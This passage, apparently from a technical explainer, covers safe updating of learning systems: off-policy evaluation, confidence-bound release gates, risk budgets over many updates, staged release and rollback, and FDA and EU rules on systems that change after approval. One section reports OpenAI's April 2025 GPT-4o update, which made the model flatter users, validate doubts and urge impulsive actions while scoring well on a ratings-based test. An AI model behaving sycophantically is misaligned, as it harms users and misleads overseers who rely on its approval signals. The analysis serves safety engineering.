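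Rao and Advani tested the manager on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They chose one set of bad training settings that made the arm reckless and another that made it too cautious, and ran each three times. Without the manager, the arm reached the target safely in 12.1% of final tests in the reckless runs and 41.3% in the cautious ones. With the manager, it did so in 76.4% and 70.5%, compared with 69.5% for runs that had sensible settings from the start. The manager went back to an earlier version only once, so the results are almost no evidence of how well it reverses bad learning. Rao and Advani also point out that a purpose-built rule would be simpler and probably more reliable for a known fault.

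Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, propose a simpler controller based on a trust score τ between 0 and 1:

$$\tau_t=\begin{cases}\min(1,\ \tau_{t-1}+\eta_{\text{up}}) & \text{if prediction errors are becoming steadier}\\ \max(0,\ \tau_{t-1}-\eta_{\text{down}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because η_down is larger than η_up, trust falls faster than it recovers. With values of 0.15 and 0.05 respectively, three good readings make up for one bad one. The system learns more slowly when trust is low.

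The controller that Zhang, Su and Li tested cuts the learning rate by 15% when reward drops sharply, rather than when prediction errors become unsteady. They disrupted training from 23 starting points by randomly reversing the learning signal. The system with the controller ended with a higher reward than the ordinary one in 13 cases and a lower reward in 10. If the controller made no difference, chance would still produce a result of 13 or more about a third of the time, so this is weak support for their claim that the method significantly reduces training failures.

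Slowing the cart's learning is right if a faulty sensor is causing its errors, but wrong if the cause is a newly sealed floor, which the cart urgently needs to learn to handle. The cart also needs a fallback policy, because learning more slowly doesn't make it drive more slowly.

### Who checks the controller

The program that checks GPT-5.4's decisions enforces the limits but can't verify the diagnosis. If GPT-5.4 misdiagnosed a slippery floor as a bad learning rate, its adjustment could still pass every check. A second learning controller could review the first, but it would need checking too. Ultimately, the checks have to rest on something the learning process can't change, such as fixed limits, a ceiling camera or a person who can stop the training.

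Rao and Advani kept their final tests hidden from the manager, so it couldn't tune the training to them. But they let it change the penalty for collisions, and so how much safety counted during training. In their experiments, the manager never set the penalty below its starting value. For a cart that works among people, engineers could fix that penalty and let the manager adjust only how fast the cart learns.

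## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

After retraining, the warehouse cart still uses its old braking rule, and nobody has tried the new one in the aisles. An update gate is the test that the new rule must pass before it replaces the old one. Because the new rule's mistakes might hurt people, engineers can use records from the old rule to estimate how well the new one would have done before trying it in the aisles.

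### Judging a new policy by the old one's records

This method, off-policy evaluation, works if the old policy chose its actions with some randomness and the system recorded the probabilities. Suppose the cart's old rule braked late at 80% of stops and early at the other 20%. A stop scores 1 if the parcels stay in place and 0 if they slide. In 100 recorded stops, all 20 early ones and 40 of the 80 late ones scored 1, so the old rule averaged 0.6.

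The new rule would brake early 90% of the time. Early stops are too rare in the records to represent it, so each one counts 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times, while each late stop counts only 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 times. The estimate for the new rule is

$$\frac{20\times 4.5+40\times 0.125}{100}=0.95.$$

When a run contains several decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

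The estimate could be high by luck, because it rests mostly on 20 early stops. To guard against such errors, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method that releases a policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches a level the user has chosen, such as the performance of the current policy. With a standard t-test, the 95% lower bound for the cart's new rule is about 0.65, which is above 0.6, so the new rule passes. With 50 stops in the same proportions, the bound would be about 0.52 and the old rule would stay in use.

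The engineers need to test a new rule on records they did not use to find it. If they test two bad candidates on the same data and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to find one candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, their algorithm returns no new policy.

The experiments compared three kinds of lower bound. The most cautious makes no assumption about how the weighted scores are distributed. With this bound, approving an improvement took up to 900 recorded runs on a simulated car that had to climb out of a valley. Another bound, which resamples the data to estimate its own uncertainty, needed as few as 50 runs, but its guarantee is only approximate. The gate wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on the car task, against a permitted 5%, and never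 did so in a small grid world or in a simulation of advertising built on a large company's data.

### Long runs and untried actions

The weights become unstable when runs are long. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, the run's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is almost zero. A few lucky or unlucky runs can then decide the result. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) compared the cautious bound with a newer one that relies on a slope limit. The cautious bound stayed near zero at every sample size tested and, according to the paper, may need 10 million runs to become tight.

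Several methods need less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) predicts the new policy's results with a learned model of the environment, which needs far less data but gives only an approximate bound. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) covers problems with a single decision. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, and reports tighter bounds than its main competitors. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) found that estimating the old policy's probabilities from the records can give more accurate results than using the true ones.

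None of these methods can provide evidence about actions that the old policy never took. Most braking rules involve no randomness. If the old rule always started braking at the same distance and the new one would start 34 centimetres earlier, the new rule has zero probability of taking any recorded action, which makes every weight, and therefore the estimate, zero. Thomas and colleagues note that the method underestimates performance in such cases, so their gate is biased towards keeping the old policy.

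The same error becomes dangerous if the engineers estimate harm instead of performance. A new rule that takes only untried actions would get an estimated collision rate of zero. The engineers can avoid this by estimating the share of stops that ended safely, so that missing evidence counts against the new rule.

The engineers could also have the old rule brake early at a random 5% of stops, provided that those stops are inside the safe set. This supplies the missing records but loses some time. A learned model is another way to fill the gap, but nobody has checked its predictions about untried actions.

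The records must also come from the conditions in which the new policy will be used. Thomas and colleagues assume that the surroundings behave the same way throughout, and warn that their guarantees are otherwise only approximate. Even if the bound is tight, a year of stops on rough concrete can't show how well a rule will work on the sealed floor.

### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

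Safe policy improvement builds this caution into the new policy before anyone tests it. One version, which Romain Laroche and colleagues developed in the late 2010s, counts how often the records contain each action *a* in each state *s*. Below a minimum count, the new policy has to copy the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\quad\text{whenever}\quad N(s,a)<N_{\min}$$

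Suppose the records contain 1,000 stops with a heavy load, 400 with early braking, 590 with medium and 10 with late, and the minimum count is 50. Late braking falls below the minimum, so it keeps its 1% share. The algorithm can move the other 99% to early or medium braking, whichever did better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, describes related methods that search for a better policy inside a learned model and bound the error of that model.

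Thomas and colleagues limit the size of a change in a different way when they have few records. They mix the old policy with the proposed one:

$$\pi_{\text{mixed}}=\alpha\,\pi_{\text{new}}+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}$$

If α is 0.5 and the old policy took an action 40% of the time, the new policy must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. On the valley task, the cautious bound needed 400 runs instead of 900 when α was chosen by testing it on held-back parts of the search data.

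Copying the old policy protects people only if the old policy was safe. When the cart first reaches the sealed floor, it has almost no records there, so the counting rule would preserve the late braking that caused the problem. The rule would also keep the probability of an untried action at zero, so the cart would never test whether that action was better. Where data is scarce, this cart should default to the fallback policy of crawling, even though it has far more experience with the old policy. Counting also fails for systems that use cameras, because no two images are identical and every count is one. Engineers then need a way to measure which situations are similar, which raises the same difficulties that Plaut and colleagues met in deciding when to ask a mentor.

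### How many clean trials an update needs

The gate can also use direct trials of the new version, in a simulator or on a closed test track. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *N* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

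At 500 stops a day, the cart would need this long:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | One cart | 200 carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days | under an hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days | about a third of a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | over 16 years | 30 days |

The last row is the rate the cart needs for a 99% chance of completing 10,000 stops without a catastrophe. If one trial fails, the engineers need to run more trials. They need about 47,000 in total to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

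The encouraging figures in the last column require every cart to run the untested rule. They also require the stops to be independent and typical of later use. Two hundred carts braking on the same dry afternoon provide much less evidence than the same number of independent, typical stops, because they would all miss a fault that appears only on a wet floor.

Each version also needs its own test record. If the engineers retrain the cart after 20,000 clean stops, they can't count those stops toward the new version unless they can show that its braking is unchanged. A company that releases every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would have to run 6,000 trials an hour to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for each version.

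Repeated releases also give bad updates more chances to get through. If each of 20 updates has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing a harmful change, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The 64% figure assumes that all 20 candidates are harmful. If only one in ten is, the chance for each release drops to 0.5% and the total to just under 10%. Both totals also assume that the tests are independent, which may be too generous. Thomas and colleagues' original paper put the risk over *k* releases at no more than twice the risk of one. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected this to *k* times the risk of one, which reaches 100% for 20 releases at 5% and so guarantees nothing. He adds that nobody had shown whether the smaller figure calculated by assuming independence, 64% here, holds for their method, because its successive tests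 share data.

The engineers can keep the total risk below 5% by allowing each of the 20 releases a risk of only 0.25%. Each test is then 20 times stricter but requires only twice as many clean trials, about 60,000 instead of 30,000, because the number required depends on the logarithm of the permitted risk.

### Spending a risk budget over many updates

Giving every release the same share of the risk is simple but wasteful if some updates promise much more than others. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, choose in advance when to update and how much risk to take each time. They suppose that a company trains a new candidate in each of *T* periods. If *V* is a policy's true average performance and π_{m(t)} is the policy in use in period *t*, they solve

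$$\max_m\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(\pi_{m(t)})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of harmful updates}\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

An update counts as harmful if the new policy is worse on average than the one it replaces. Frequent updates bring improvements sooner, but successive candidates differ little, so chance often makes the newer one worse. Waiting longer between updates lets the improvement grow larger than this random variation.

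To find a schedule, the algorithm replays the learning process on many past or simulated datasets. For every pair of periods, it records how often the later candidate was worse than the earlier one. A schedule is a path through the periods, and each jump along it adds some risk. The algorithm finds the path with the highest performance that stays within the risk budget.

For long horizons, Zhou and colleagues derive the best waiting time. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

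$$h\approx\frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\,\ln\frac{T}{\varepsilon}$$

where μ is the average improvement per period and σ measures its noise. Halving the noise cuts the wait to a quarter. A stricter budget costs little by comparison, since ε again appears only inside a logarithm.

#### Simulated learning and a stroke trial

The synthetic test used 400 simulated learning histories for each of three noise levels. In each history, an algorithm used 300 observations to learn whom to treat and produced 60 candidate policies. Zhou and colleagues also used records of 19,285 patients from the International Stroke Trial to learn which patients should receive aspirin. A good outcome meant being alive and independent six months later. They resampled the patients to build 500 learning histories with 46 candidate policies each, and scored the policies on 3,857 patients they had set aside.

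| Setting | Expected harmful updates if every candidate goes live | Smallest budget at which the schedule includes an update |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy learning | 27.5 of 59 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 27.6 of 59 | 0.03 |
| Clear learning | 24.9 of 59 | 0 |
| Stroke trial | 22.5 of 45 | 0.43 |

Each candidate update was about as likely to be harmful as not, even in the setting where learning was clearest. In that setting, with a budget of 0.01 harmful updates, the planned schedule achieved 82% of the gain from updating every time, compared with 53% for the best schedule with fixed intervals. A schedule with chosen dates but equal risk for every update trailed the planned schedule by at most 6 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing good dates, with a little more from dividing the risk unevenly.

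The stroke result is less encouraging than the paper's summary, which reports better tradeoffs on real clinical data. A budget of 0.43 for one update means accepting a 43% chance that it makes treatment worse. A hospital with that evidence should probably keep its current policy. Zhou and colleagues used the same estimates to select the schedules and report their results, so real performance could be lower.

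Their budget limits the number of harmful updates but not how much harm each one does. An update that delays each parcel by a second uses as much of the budget as one that doubles the collision rate. They acknowledge this and leave severity to future work. The method also assumes that the population stays the same and that releasing a policy doesn't affect the data used to train the next one. The sealed floor violates the first assumption, and a cart that learns from its own driving violates the second. The schedule is fixed before the candidates exist, so engineers would still need a gate that can reject a candidate once it arrives.

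### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new version receives live inputs and calculates what it would do, while the old version keeps control. The cart's log might show that the new rule would have braked 34 centimetres earlier at one stop and not at all at another. This can reveal software crashes, slow calculations and absurd commands under real conditions at almost no risk.

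A test in which the old rule still controls the cart can't show what the new rule's actions would have led to. If the new rule's earlier stops would make other carts queue in the aisle, that queue won't form during the test. To observe such effects, someone has to let the new rule control the cart.

Staged release limits the damage when that happens. Suppose the new rule has a fault that appears at one stop in 1,000. If the engineers release it on all 200 carts, they should expect about 100 faults on the first day. If they start with one cart, they should expect about three faults in six days, with a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They can then move to ten carts and later to the whole fleet. The first cart should work on both floors and carry heavy loads, since a week of carrying light parcels on concrete would reveal little about how the rule works in other conditions. A small first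 stage will still miss faults that arise only when many updated carts meet, and faults that take months to develop, such as faster brake wear.

Rollback means restoring the previous version. It works best if the engineers decide beforehand what will trigger it, for example any stop that ends within 20 centimetres of a person. Otherwise they will have to argue about the threshold while the carts are still running, perhaps with the people who wanted the update. They also need to restore everything else that shapes the system's behaviour. If an agent keeps notes and tools, restoring its old weights won't fix drift caused by the notes.

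The previous version may no longer be safe by the time an update is withdrawn. Rolling back to the braking rule for concrete after the floor has been sealed would bring back the original fault. The engineers should test the rollback version under current conditions too, and have the carts crawl if it fails the test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bad update can pass several kinds of test before it is released. OpenAI withdrew one such update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

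OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

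The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Its results on automated tests of ability and behaviour were generally good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

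Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and released the update. The company now calls this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would also tend to do well in the test. A larger trial wouldn't have solved this, because the rule of 3/*N* applies only to failures that the test can detect, and the test would have counted each pleased user as a trial without a failure.

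The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. This case was easier than the cart's because the old version was still suitable. But the release had reached everyone before the company understood what the first users were experiencing.

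OpenAI then said that problems with deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. The company also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

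Giving testers' doubts more weight addresses the mistake most directly, because testers had raised doubts before the release. But OpenAI sets no rule for how strong such doubts must be to stop a release, so the next decision will again depend on the people who make it. The new sycophancy tests will catch this fault if it returns, though they may not catch a different one.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

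Regulators who approve a product have to decide which later changes need a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a significant change to a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get a set of future changes approved along with the device.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The 2024 edition explains these parts in detail. The plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, each with acceptance criteria set in advance. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come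 from different sites. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a model on new data of the same kind, or to accept images from another make of scanner, but the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The plan may include automatic updates, but the manufacturer has to state how often they will happen, from once a year to continuously, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital. The FDA suggests setting limits on how far these updates can go. A similar plan for the cart might let software adjust the assumed friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.6 and require a person to approve any value outside that range. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 version, adds that the update procedures include monitoring in real use and criteria for rollback.

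The guidance isn't binding, but the plan has legal force once the FDA authorizes it. A significant change that departs from the plan probably needs a new application, and selling a device that departs from its plan can lead to seizure or a court order.

These plans suit devices whose changes the manufacturer controls. But generative AI products often rely on another company's model, which may change after the device goes on sale. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices, which is not official policy, and asked for comments by 19 October. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* reports that the options for testing them include running a device without letting its output affect care, as in shadow running. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether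 to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would make rollback more important, because monitoring protects patients only if the manufacturer can act on the results.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

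Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. This would apply to the cart's route planner, which shapes its own training data, if the cart counted as high-risk and the planner's outputs became biased as a result. Under the same paragraph, systems can achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans.

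The EU has postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

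Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer can quickly make only the changes it foresaw. If the plan didn't cover a new floor surface, a regulated cart might need a fresh review just when its braking had become dangerous. The manufacturer could prepare for this by including a crawling mode in the original approval, for the cart to use during the review.
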